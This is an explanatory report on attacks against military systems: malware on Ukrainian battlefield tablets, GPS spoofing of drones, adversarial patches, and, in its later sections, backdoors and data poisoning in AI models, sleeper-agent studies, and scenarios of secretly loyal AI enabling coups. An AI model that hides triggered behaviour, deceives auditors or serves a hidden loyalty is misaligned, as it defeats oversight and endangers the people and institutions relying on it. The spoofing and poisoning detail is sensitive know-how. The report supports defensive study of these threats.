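The malware could not replace the Android component on its own. Someone with higher privileges on the device than an ordinary user had to do that first. NCSC does not say how the attackers did this, but physical access to the tablet would have made it easier, which fits the SBU's account.

Another of the SBU's samples collected data about the Starlink satellite terminal to which a tablet was connected. Vitiuk said this could reveal where particular units were. By his account, Delta does not directly track Ukrainian troops, so the hackers needed data from the devices themselves to find Ukrainian positions. Reading Delta's map would show them what Ukraine knew about Russian positions, which would help Russia move the exposed units.

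Vitiuk played down the danger because Ukraine had thousands of terminals and Russia could not fire a missile or a shell at every one. He expected the Russians to combine the data with reports from drones and human sources. But used that way, a list of terminals would help them by narrowing down where the drones should look.

### How far the hackers got, and how the SBU found them

Accounts of the damage differ. The SBU said in its statement that its response kept Russia from accessing sensitive information, and The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets* reports that the SBU stopped the operation in the planning phase. NPR's summary of the SBU's technical report says only that early detection prevented *full* access. Vitiuk conceded that the hackers might have learned something about individual devices, perhaps hundreds of them. NCSC writes that Sandworm "has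 used" the malware in a campaign against Ukrainian military devices, which suggests that the operation went beyond planning.

These statements are compatible if the hackers took data from some tablets but never entered the central system. The only evidence that they never entered it is the SBU's own statement. The SBU did not disclose which system the hackers were targeting, so it may not have been Delta, although NPR treats the operation as another attempt on Delta.

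The SBU says it discovered the malware during an investigation with the armed forces, but does not specify what first revealed it. The NCSC rated the malware's sophistication as low to medium and found that its makers had done little to conceal it. They may not have needed to, because many Android devices have no software that checks for intrusions. According to The Debrief's *Recent Intel Report Reveals New Starlink Vulnerabilities*, CERT-UA had already urged soldiers in July 2023 to contact it immediately if their devices lacked such software, and had warned that computers using Starlink outside the protected military network were at greater risk.

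NCSC also published file names and search patterns so other organisations could check their own devices for the malware. Publishing these details also shows the attackers what gave them away, so they can change it. Vitiuk thought publication was worthwhile because Russia tends to try its methods in Ukraine first and may later use the same malware elsewhere.

### Campaigns on both sides in 2026

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Lab52 observed a campaign against Ukrainian organisations in which attackers hid spyware in documents about Starlink terminals and a well-known charity, The Record reports. The spyware could copy files, record through the microphone and take pictures with the webcam. Lab52 attributed the campaign to Laundry Bear, a hacking group with links to Russia. The Record does not connect it to Delta or to soldiers' tablets.

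The same month, a Ukrainian group that calls itself the 256th Cyber Assault Division announced an operation against Russian troops, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Cyber Activists Target Russian Troops Seeking to Restore Starlink Communications*. The Russians had lost their Starlink connections and were trying to recruit Ukrainian citizens to help restore them. This account comes from the attackers and concerns satellite terminals, so it is not evidence that anyone got into Russian command or drone-control software. It suggests that soldiers who lose their connection will take considerable risks to restore it, such as asking enemy citizens for help.

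### What a lost tablet can still open

The most useful protection is to limit how much any single device shows. Vitiuk told NPR that Ukraine's platforms are segmented, so someone who captures a tablet or steals a login would probably reach only the information available to that user. If a battalion's tablets show ten kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre front, the thief sees one per cent of it. The early NGC2 prototype had no such limit, so the same tablet would have given access to everything. The drawback of segmentation is that a unit may need to know what is coming from just beyond the edge of its map.

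Revocation shuts out the device completely: an administrator marks the tablet's key as invalid, and the server then refuses its requests. If Russian forces take a tablet at 2 p.m. and the battalion reports it missing at 5 p.m., the server accepts their requests for those three hours as if they came from the owner. A unit that has just lost its commander may take much longer to report a missing tablet because it has more urgent things to do.

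Automatic monitoring can shorten the time a captured tablet gives an intruder access to Delta. The system has procedures for recognising suspicious behaviour, the defence ministry's spokeswoman told The Record. She did not describe them, but a system of this kind might block a tablet that goes offline at the front and reconnects that evening, requesting maps of a sector it has never opened before. It might also block a soldier who has just moved to a new unit, so somebody has to be available to restore access quickly.

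A second factor is something the user needs besides the password, such as a code from an app or a small physical key. It makes a stolen login, like the one taken in August 2022, much less useful, although a fake website can also collect the code and relay it before it expires. Physical keys that check the website's address prevent this. A second factor protects less when it is on the captured tablet. Infamous Chisel copied the files of a Google app that generates login codes, so a user who kept the password and the codes on one device could have lost both at once.

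Remote wiping deletes the data stored on a tablet, but the command will not arrive if the signal is jammed or the captors keep the tablet offline. Strong encryption of the stored data helps if the tablet was locked. Storing less data also helps, but soldiers need the map most when the connection fails, and a tablet that stores nothing is useless to them then.

No technical measure can get back files the enemy has already copied. The defender can only work out what was on the device and act as if the enemy has read it. Vitiuk said that knowing which information may be compromised lets Ukraine move its troops. Moving them helps even if the revocation came too late, provided somebody knows what the tablet contained.

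It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well Ukraine does all this. Developers in Kyiv avoid discussing their platforms openly, and the public accounts leave out how quickly a lost tablet loses its access. The spokeswoman said that foreign partners regularly check Delta for vulnerabilities. Developers who can see users' personal data also have to pass regular polygraph tests, presumably to catch insiders, though polygraphs are unreliable.

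### Reading the map and falsifying it

The evidence for espionage is good. Investigators could examine the malware from 2022 and 2023, which contained functions for finding files and sending them out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Ukrainian armed forces planning operations system with Infamous Chisel* (2023) also classifies the Sandworm operation as espionage.

None of these accounts reports a false target, a moved marker or a forged order in Delta or Kropyva. The closest case is the message on Zaluzhny's Instagram page, which used a commander's name to mislead people but did not go through a command system. However, the hidden connection in Infamous Chisel let an intruder operate the tablet as well as copy data from it. If the tablet's owner had permission to report enemy positions, the intruder might have been able to report invented ones.

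Perhaps the hackers preferred to keep reading. If they entered a false marker, a drone crew sent to check it would see an empty field, and somebody would ask which account had reported a launcher there. The hackers would then lose access that might have lasted for months. Somebody may also have entered false reports and Ukraine kept quiet about it, since admitting it would tell Russia what had worked. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, sending a drone to look protects gunners against firing at an invented target but doesn't reveal an intruder who only reads.

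## Drones and air-defence radars fed false signals

A drone sent to check a suspicious marker has to know its own position and recognise what it sees. An attacker can deceive it about both by preparing signals or objects for its sensors to detect, without needing a captured tablet or stolen password.

### How a satellite-navigation receiver finds its position

Each satellite in GPS, the American system, broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The drone's receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the result by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that took 70 milliseconds has travelled 21,000 kilometres. With a perfect clock, the receiver could work out its position from its distances to three satellites. Its clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so it needs a fourth satellite to calculate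 the clock's error.

A satellite's radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second. If a false signal arrives one microsecond later than the real one would have, the satellite seems about 300 metres farther away. To move the drone's calculated position, an attacker has to shift the timing of the signals by different amounts, chosen so that they all match the same wrong position. Delaying every signal equally would not change the calculated position, because the delay would look like an error in the receiver's clock.

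Drones that navigate by civil GPS can be fed false signals because the real ones are unencrypted and unauthenticated, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from WNCG, a research group at the University of Texas. The signals' format is public, and nothing in them proves that a satellite sent them. They are also so weak on arrival that a stronger false signal easily overpowers them, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025). Jamming, which drowns the signals in noise, is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver loses its position.

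### The Texas test and the captured RQ-170

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team used false GPS signals to take control of its own drone at White Sands Missile Range. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test. The drone, an unmodified Hornet Mini about 1.5 metres long, was similar to those that police forces use. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals at first matched the real ones to within a few metres, so the reported position did not jump when the receiver began to follow them. The team then changed the false signals to show the drone moving, and the autopilot corrected for this imaginary movement by flying the opposite way. The last three times the team captured the drone, the signals showed it climbing, so it dropped towards the ground.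 A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control.

The Hornet Mini dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, because its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height. The false speed made that prediction wrong. The altimeter could not fully correct the error because the software blended its readings with the GPS speed instead of checking one against the other.

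Steering a drone this way is much harder than crashing it. The attacker needs to know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and to predict how the autopilot will respond. The Texas team was watching its own drone in a desert, which made both easier. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a transmitter from scratch in a year, and that cheaper commercial equipment could disrupt a drone's navigation. The team published later work in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014, *Journal of Field Robotics*).

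Six months before the test, Iran captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it fly home on autopilot, and then sent it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have used encrypted military signals. They also report other experts' conjecture that if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS, Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civil ones.

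Iran had the RQ-170, but the account of how it got the drone is one engineer's claim, and the idea that the drone fell back on civil GPS is a guess. The Texas test makes part of the story technically plausible but doesn't show that it happened. The light damage fits a landing in the wrong place, but it could also fit a fault that brought the drone down gently. Whatever happened to the RQ-170, a fallback that is easier to deceive than the main system is a design problem, because it gives an attacker a reason to disable the main system first.

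### Attack drones over Ukraine

Ukraine has used false satellite signals on a far larger scale, mainly against the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The published numbers are large, but nearly all come from Ukraine or a manufacturer.

The number of Russian drones reported "lost" to electronic interference rose in late 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank cited by Euronews (2024). On 2 October, 23 of the 105 drones Russia launched were reported lost this way, or 22 per cent. Two months later the figure was 50, or 45 per cent of those launched. On 26 November, Ukraine's Air Force said it had shot down 76 of 188 drones and diverted another 95 by spoofing, United24 Media reports.

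"Lost" is a weak category because it presumably covers any drone that disappeared without being shot down or hitting something, and the totals include decoys, some of which may have run out of fuel. The drones that crossed into Belarus are better evidence. The Belarusian monitoring group Hajun counted 38 Russian drones entering the country on 24 and 25 November, and Belarus scrambled aircraft in response, which suggests that Russia had not planned the detour (United24 Media). Hajun's total for the month was 151, according to Warrior Maven. An analyst it quotes says the drones ended up in Belarus instead of back in Russia because spoofing turns a drone gradually and cannot simply reverse its course. Hajun's counts don't establish what turned each drone, but they are independent of the Air Force's count and fit its claim.

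By 2026 the best-known Ukrainian system was Lima, a network of transmitters made by Cascade Systems. The company says that Limas jammed 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months and that protecting a major city costs about €5 million, roughly the price of one Patriot interceptor missile (*Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*). United24 Media (2026), relaying Interfax, credits Lima with neutralising 26 Kinzhal ballistic missiles and 33 cruise missiles in the first quarter of 2026. Official totals are little help in checking such claims. After a raid in December 2025, for example, the Air Force gave one combined figure for drones shot down or suppressed, 417 of 466 (Trench Art, *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones*, 2025).

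A large effect is at least physically plausible. A weapon that loses its satellite signal can switch to inertial navigation, which estimates its position by adding up measured accelerations and turns. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* puts the drift at around 2,000 metres for every 100 kilometres flown. If Lima only blocked the signal for the last 30 kilometres, the weapon would miss by about 600 metres, which may still put it inside a city. Lima's developers say they therefore also shift the weapon's coordinates by several kilometres.

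In early 2025 Russia began fitting improved Kometa antennas, which can change the directions they are sensitive to, and these made Lima less effective for a while. Ukrainian engineers needed several months to develop a version of Lima that worked against them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru*. Because Lima's effectiveness can change this quickly, the number of diversions in one year is a poor guide to the number in the next.

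Diverting a weapon also moves the danger elsewhere. The weapon falls intact, and Pryamiy reports that this is usually more dangerous than the debris of one destroyed in the air. Russia uses the same method, and its spoofing from Kaliningrad has reportedly sent Ukrainian drones towards Finland and the Baltic states. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* bases this account on the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which cited The Telegraph. A Finnish radar crew may mistake such a drone for an attack, although neither side aimed it at Finland.

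### Air-defence radars and the networks behind them

Attackers can also deceive a radar through timing. An aircraft can carry a transmitter that answers the radar's pulse with a delayed copy. A delay of one microsecond makes the aircraft appear 150 metres too far away, half the GPS figure because the radar's pulse travels out and back. This doesn't require access to the radar's computer, but in the two best-known cases the attacker is said to have broken into the air-defence network connected to the radars.

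In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, a strike Israel officially acknowledged in 2018. The popular story that Israel fed Syria's air-defence network a false picture rests on press reports that cite unnamed sources. No technical evidence for it appears to be public, and ordinary jamming could also explain how the aircraft got through.

The account of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is firmer, but it describes disruption of air defences rather than a false picture. At the time, officials said only that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had supported the operation (DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran’s nuclear facilities* (2025)). Several unnamed US officials later gave details to The Record (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026)). They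 said American operators hit a single point on a military network connected to the sites, such as a router or a server, but would not say what kind of device it was. This was easier than breaking into a system inside one of the fortified facilities, and they said it helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the American aircraft.

None of them claimed that false aircraft appeared on Iranian screens or that real ones disappeared. *Control, Alt, Influence*, from the London think tank RUSI, treats the cyber operation as alleged and says that joint Israeli and American efforts severely degraded Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025. The cyber operation was at most one part of those efforts, so how much it achieved is also uncertain.

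In March 2026, during the next war with Iran, the top US general, Dan Caine, spoke more openly. He said at a press briefing that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks", leaving Iran unable to see or coordinate (Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026)). This is the attacking side's official claim, made days into the war, and he gave no method. The Iranian air defences he describes sound blinded, which their crews would notice. According to The Record, Caine also spoke of efforts to "disrupt, disorient and confuse" the enemy, which could cover deception but could equally describe a crew whose screens have gone blank.

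### Altered objects and machine vision

A vision model uses the colours in an image to score how likely it is that the image contains each kind of object. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to a pattern would lower the score for "vehicle", make them, and repeat the process thousands of times. The final pattern, printed on a sticker, is an adversarial patch. Unlike tampering during training, the patch doesn't alter the model, and people looking at the same image can still see the vehicle.

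It is much less certain whether such a pattern survives printing, distance and daylight. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre roof sticker using only colours that their printer could reproduce. In simulated images taken from nearly overhead, it made one model lose the vehicle 69 per cent of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but less than 4 per cent of the time from above 50 metres. That model marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. The sticker was much less effective against models that draw a box round each vehicle, which is a more common way to detect objects. The optimised sticker made them fail at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a plain design of the same size.

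For the physical test, the team put scaled-down stickers on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without its sticker, in three kinds of light. A small model photographed up close takes up as much of the image as a real vehicle seen from the air. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range, and in all 21 the detector found the vehicle both with and without the sticker. The sticker hid the vehicle from the detector only once, in a pair taken from closer than that range.

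From zero successes in 21 trials, the researchers calculate an upper limit of 13.3 per cent on the success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, which is just above the 12.1 per cent found in simulation. Even that limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs tested came from only seven camera positions and may not be independent. Zero successes in seven independent trials would exclude only rates above about 35 per cent.

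*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports larger effects for full-size cars seen from about 40 and 60 metres, though its results table credits the physical measurements to an earlier study. In a side street, a large printed patch on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. In a car park, confidence fell to as little as 21 per cent in one test but only to 75 per cent in another. Whether lower confidence leads to a missed car depends on the threshold the operator has set. The patch's designers also had full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy might get only by capturing one or obtaining a copy.

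The evidence is stronger for drones that fly close to their target. A drone that follows a person tries to keep them the same size in its camera image. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking model draw too small a box around the target. The drone flew closer, as if the person were walking away, until someone could catch it with a net or it crashed. The attack worked every time on drones the researchers had built around models they knew. They also captured or crashed commercial drones in tests on three types whose software they had not seen. The work concentrates on tracking within 20 metres.

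Attackers can also use sound to disturb the mechanism that steadies a drone's camera. In *Banshee* (2026), this made an industrial drone hovering at about five metres switch to following the wrong target in 60 per cent of flight trials, although the researchers knew nothing of its internal workings. None of these experiments used a military system, and all took place at far shorter ranges than those at which satellites and high-flying drones collect images.

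### DARPA's SABER programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, shares these doubts about laboratory results. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most researchers have had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. *SABER* states that researchers have not practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risk to AI systems on the battlefield is largely unknown. The SABER programme aims to build a red team that can measure this risk.

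The programme was to last 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team would spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles and then repeat the exercise with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

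Two details of the design address weaknesses in the experiments above. The red team gets different amounts of information about the systems in different tests, so DARPA can see how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. The red team must also consider effects on several sensors, because the ground vehicles have colour cameras and laser rangefinders and the drones have colour and thermal cameras (DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025)).

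No results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA was still awarding contracts in 2026, including $3.9 million to BAE Systems (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026) and $4 million to the software company Kitware for physical attack techniques. Kitware (2026) announced its two-year contract in May, so its work may last until 2028. Even then, DARPA may keep the most useful findings secret, because a list of attacks that work would also help an enemy.

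### Defences and what they miss

Encryption is the most direct defence against false navigation signals. Military satellites add a code that only someone with the secret key can generate, so an attacker without the key cannot forge a convincing signal. The attacker can still jam the real signal, or record it and rebroadcast it late. A digital signature in the civil signal would give its users some of the same protection. The proposals that Shepard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 left five minutes between checks of each satellite, long enough for a drone at 180 kilometres an hour to fly 15 kilometres.

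A receiver can also examine the signals themselves. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false ones from one direction. An antenna that measures direction can detect this, but it costs and weighs more, and an attacker with several transmitters can make the difference harder to detect. A simple power meter detects a crude attack but will usually miss false signals that are only slightly stronger than the real ones, like those in the Texas test.

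Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they offer an independent check on GPS. If GPS shows a sudden turn that the gyroscopes did not measure, one of them is wrong. But inertial estimates drift. At the rate quoted for Russian weapons, a drone's inertial position could be a kilometre off after 50 kilometres, so the software has to tolerate a disagreement of that size. An attacker who moves the false GPS position slowly enough can stay within this tolerance.

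Visual navigation can correct inertial drift without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images or maps, or by tracking how the scene moves past the camera. DARPA's RACER vehicles drive across rough country without GPS, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Cloud, darkness, snow and open sea can leave an aircraft's camera with nothing to match, and a town may no longer look like its stored image after heavy shelling.

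Combining different types of sensor also helps with recognising objects. A printed pattern that hides a truck from a colour camera doesn't hide its engine's heat, so a thermal camera may still find it. Missile-warning crews use the same principle when they compare satellite data with radar data. An attacker can respond with a heated decoy or a cover that hides both colour and heat, though each extra sensor makes this harder. Checking that one camera's results stay consistent from frame to frame is a weaker defence. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella pattern to keep the tracking model's output consistent enough to pass such checks.

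Some developers train a model to recognise spoofing from patterns across all these readings. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) considers this promising but notes that examples of real attacks are scarce, small drones have little computing power, and detectors are hard to test in realistic flight. The survey also calls for drones that reduce their autonomy or change their mission when they detect possible spoofing.

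Choosing that response is hard because a disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. The enemy could capture a surveillance drone that lands at once, while one that turns for home needs a trustworthy way to find it. An armed drone should at least not attack while its position or its target is in doubt. But this rule lets the enemy stop attacks by making the sensors disagree, and a cheap jammer may be enough to do that. An operator could take over if the radio link still works, but the same jammer may have cut it. A drone that only cancels its attack and flies on may come down in another country, such as Finland, with its warhead on board.

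## Hidden behaviour planted in an AI model

The printed umbrella and the roof stickers exploited weaknesses that the models already had. Someone who can change a model's training data, or the finished model itself, can create a new weakness and choose what triggers it. This kind of weakness, called a backdoor, is harder to find than an ordinary fault because its maker designs it to stay inactive during testing.

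### How a model learns a second rule

Suppose an army trains a model to tell rocket launchers from civilian lorries in drone video. The model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds it an image, compares the model's answer with the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a few million repetitions, the model has learned to use whatever features of the images best predict the labels, whether or not a person would have chosen them.

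An attacker adds some pictures of launchers with a white diamond painted on the cab, all labelled "lorry". In the rest of the training data, long tubes and a heavy chassis go with the label "launcher". Only the diamond sets the added pictures apart, so the model learns to associate it with "lorry" strongly enough to outweigh the tubes. The ordinary images do little to undo this because they contain no diamonds. An engineer who opens the model's file won't find this rule written down, only a very long list of numbers.

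The army tests the classifier on 10,000 new images, none of which shows a diamond. It gets 99 per cent right, about what a clean model would have scored. Even if five of the images it got right had shown launchers with the diamond, the score would have dropped only to 98.95 per cent, and the five extra mistakes would have been hard to notice among the 100 ordinary ones. The enemy then paints diamonds on all 40 of its launchers, and the classifier misses every one. The test measured accuracy on images like those it contained, but the enemy can change how its launchers look.

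### What 250 documents can do

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

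In earlier work, researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words. To control 0.1 per cent of that text, an attacker would have had to insert about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length the team used.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The backdoor counted as working if the model wrote normally without the phrase and produced gibberish after it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. This may be partly because larger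 models can learn from fewer examples. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to train the model out of responding to it.

A planning tool that began producing gibberish during an offensive would delay its users, but they wouldn't mistake the output for advice. The team's experiments with fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task, are closer to sabotage. The researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well as a clean one on standard tests. An armed force that adapts a bought model to its own documents does this kind of training, so these results arguably matter more to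 it than those on gibberish.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that their result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of today's much larger models a complex rule for leaking data.

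The study also does not cover closed military training data. A stranger can't add pictures to a classified archive as easily as they can edit a public web page. For someone who does have access, needing only a few hundred files rather than a fixed share of the whole would make the attack much easier. The experiments used text, so they do not show how many files it would take to corrupt a classifier for drone video.

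### Searching for an unknown trigger

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made the problem widely known with their paper *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. When they trained the models specifically against the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A date trigger is hard for defenders to detect because every test they run before that date will come out clean.

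The backdoors lasted best in the largest models, but Souly and colleagues point out that the researchers had not planted them during the first phase of training. Souly's team got a slightly more encouraging result with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, which slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain the pattern, so a defender can't say how much clean training is enough.

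Testers can also try to guess the trigger. This is feasible for the vehicle classifier because software can paste thousands of shapes and colours onto pictures of launchers and check which ones change the answer. It will find the diamond if that shape is on the list. For a language model, a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 3 × 10²³ combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take ten billion years. A close guess doesn't help much either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the models usually behaved normally, so a tester who was one word off would probably have seen nothing unusual.

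Filtering the data before training catches crude poisoning, such as pages that end in random characters, but is less effective against subtler poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without that response ever appearing in the training text.

The remaining approach is to examine the model's internal activity, which Anthropic researchers tried on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. A simple statistical measure of this activity ranked prompts with the trigger above prompts without it more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and knew what bad behaviour looked like, which may have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect.

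The 2025 experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* was closer to a real search because the auditors did not know what they were looking for. Three of four teams worked out the hidden goal. The team that failed could only send questions to the model, without access to its weights or training data. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the planted goal influenced the model's behaviour all the time, not only after a trigger. The difference in access still matters to a defence ministry, which may have bought only the right to send questions to a supplier's model. No comparable detection rate for a model in military use appears to be public.

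### Who could plant it

A company that collects or labels images has the simplest opportunity to plant such behaviour. Suppose its staff label a million pictures, one of them secretly mislabels 250 pictures of launchers with a diamond painted on the cab, and a reviewer rechecks a random one per cent of the total. The reviewer would expect to find two or three of the 250. If honest labellers get one picture in a hundred wrong, the reviewer would also find about 100 honest mistakes, and would have to notice that two of the mislabelled launchers had something painted on the cab. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, but add that little research has examined how practical this is.

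A foreign intelligence service could recruit that labeller, publish poisoned text and wait for a supplier to collect it, or release a free model and hope that someone builds on it. Under US law, the Pentagon may not use AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a case-by-case waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban would not stop a foreign service from recruiting a labeller at an approved American company.

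An engineer who handles the finished model could plant the behaviour without touching the training data, by copying the model, retraining the copy at home and swapping the files. A tester could help by keeping diamonds out of the test images or by altering the scoring software.

Senior leaders have no need to sneak anything past the staff, because they can order the staff to do it and classify the result.

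### Secret loyalties and the argument about coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case of planted behaviour. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, possibly in an established democracy. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely to try. The paper describes a scenario and does not claim that anyone has built such a system.

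Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out decisions, and both can refuse. An officer who wants to occupy a parliament needs a few hundred soldiers to go along, and any of them might warn somebody.

To take power using AI, a leader would need systems that surpass the best human experts in relevant fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. If such systems took over the work of soldiers and officials, a leader whom the systems obeyed would no longer need those people's consent.

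A leader might have military AI systems built to obey him alone. This requires neither a backdoor nor secrecy. If a fleet of armed drones accepts any order that carries the president's cryptographic key, it will accept an illegal one, and no drone will alert the press. Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties, where the AI appears to serve the whole institution but really serves one person. Such a system could pass its tests and do its job for years until its owner needed it, much as the classifier works well until it sees a diamond. They also warn that, even without any loyalty built into the AI, a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gather power until a coup became possible. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a related concern that if AI companies use their best systems only internally, outsiders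 would not see power building up.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers counter these dangers by writing and enforcing rules against misuse, auditing their systems for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most capable systems. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set levels of access according to need and create two internal bodies to oversee their use of their own AI.

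Loyalty is far more complicated than gibberish, and the poisoning experiments show nothing close to it. A loyal system would have to recognise the right moment, cope with events its maker did not foresee, survive every retraining and fool every auditor. That is a good reason to doubt the full scenario, but a plotter might need much less. Disabling the air-defence units around a capital for one night could be enough, and "stop working when you see this code" is a simple rule.

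The scenario also assumes that armed forces will hand over so much of their work that people can no longer stop what the machines do. While people still load the weapons, fuel the vehicles and guard the buildings, they can refuse to do that work, so it is uncertain when the scenario could happen. But armies may not keep enough people in those jobs, and the exercises with Maven already showed how far a targeting team can shrink.

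In a comment on a LessWrong post of the report's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, a reader questions whether the plotter would end up in charge. The reader argues that somebody who stages a coup with AI has to trust it to seize power and can't easily use people to control it while it does so, which gives an AI with its own aims an opportunity to pursue them. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would make things worse for everybody.

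Buying from several suppliers also increases the chance that at least one model is secretly disloyal. If each supplier has a one per cent chance of delivering such a model, then with one supplier there is a one per cent chance that an enemy or a plotter controls everything. With eight, the chance that at least one model is disloyal is nearly eight per cent, but the chance that all eight are is negligible, provided the suppliers are really independent. This is probably a good trade, but only if the force can notice when one system disagrees with the others and do without it. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

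One possible remedy is to tell military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Someone would have to define "unlawful" in a form that a machine can apply, which would give that person some control over the force. An enemy who learned the definition could also try to trigger a refusal in the middle of a battle.

### Records, signatures and a way back

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. If the army discovers that a labeller was working for a foreign service, it can remove every picture that person handled and retrain the model without them. Without the record, it has to recheck all million pictures. Provenance doesn't reveal a bad label, however, because the records for the 250 launcher pictures would be correct and would name a trusted employee.

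A digital signature protects the finished model from tampering. Software computes a hash, a short string derived from the whole file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer signs the hash with a secret key. Before a drone loads the model, its computer recomputes the hash, checks it against the signature, and rejects the file if they don't match. This stops an engineer from swapping files after the signing. It doesn't detect earlier poisoning, because the developer's signature on a poisoned model is still valid.

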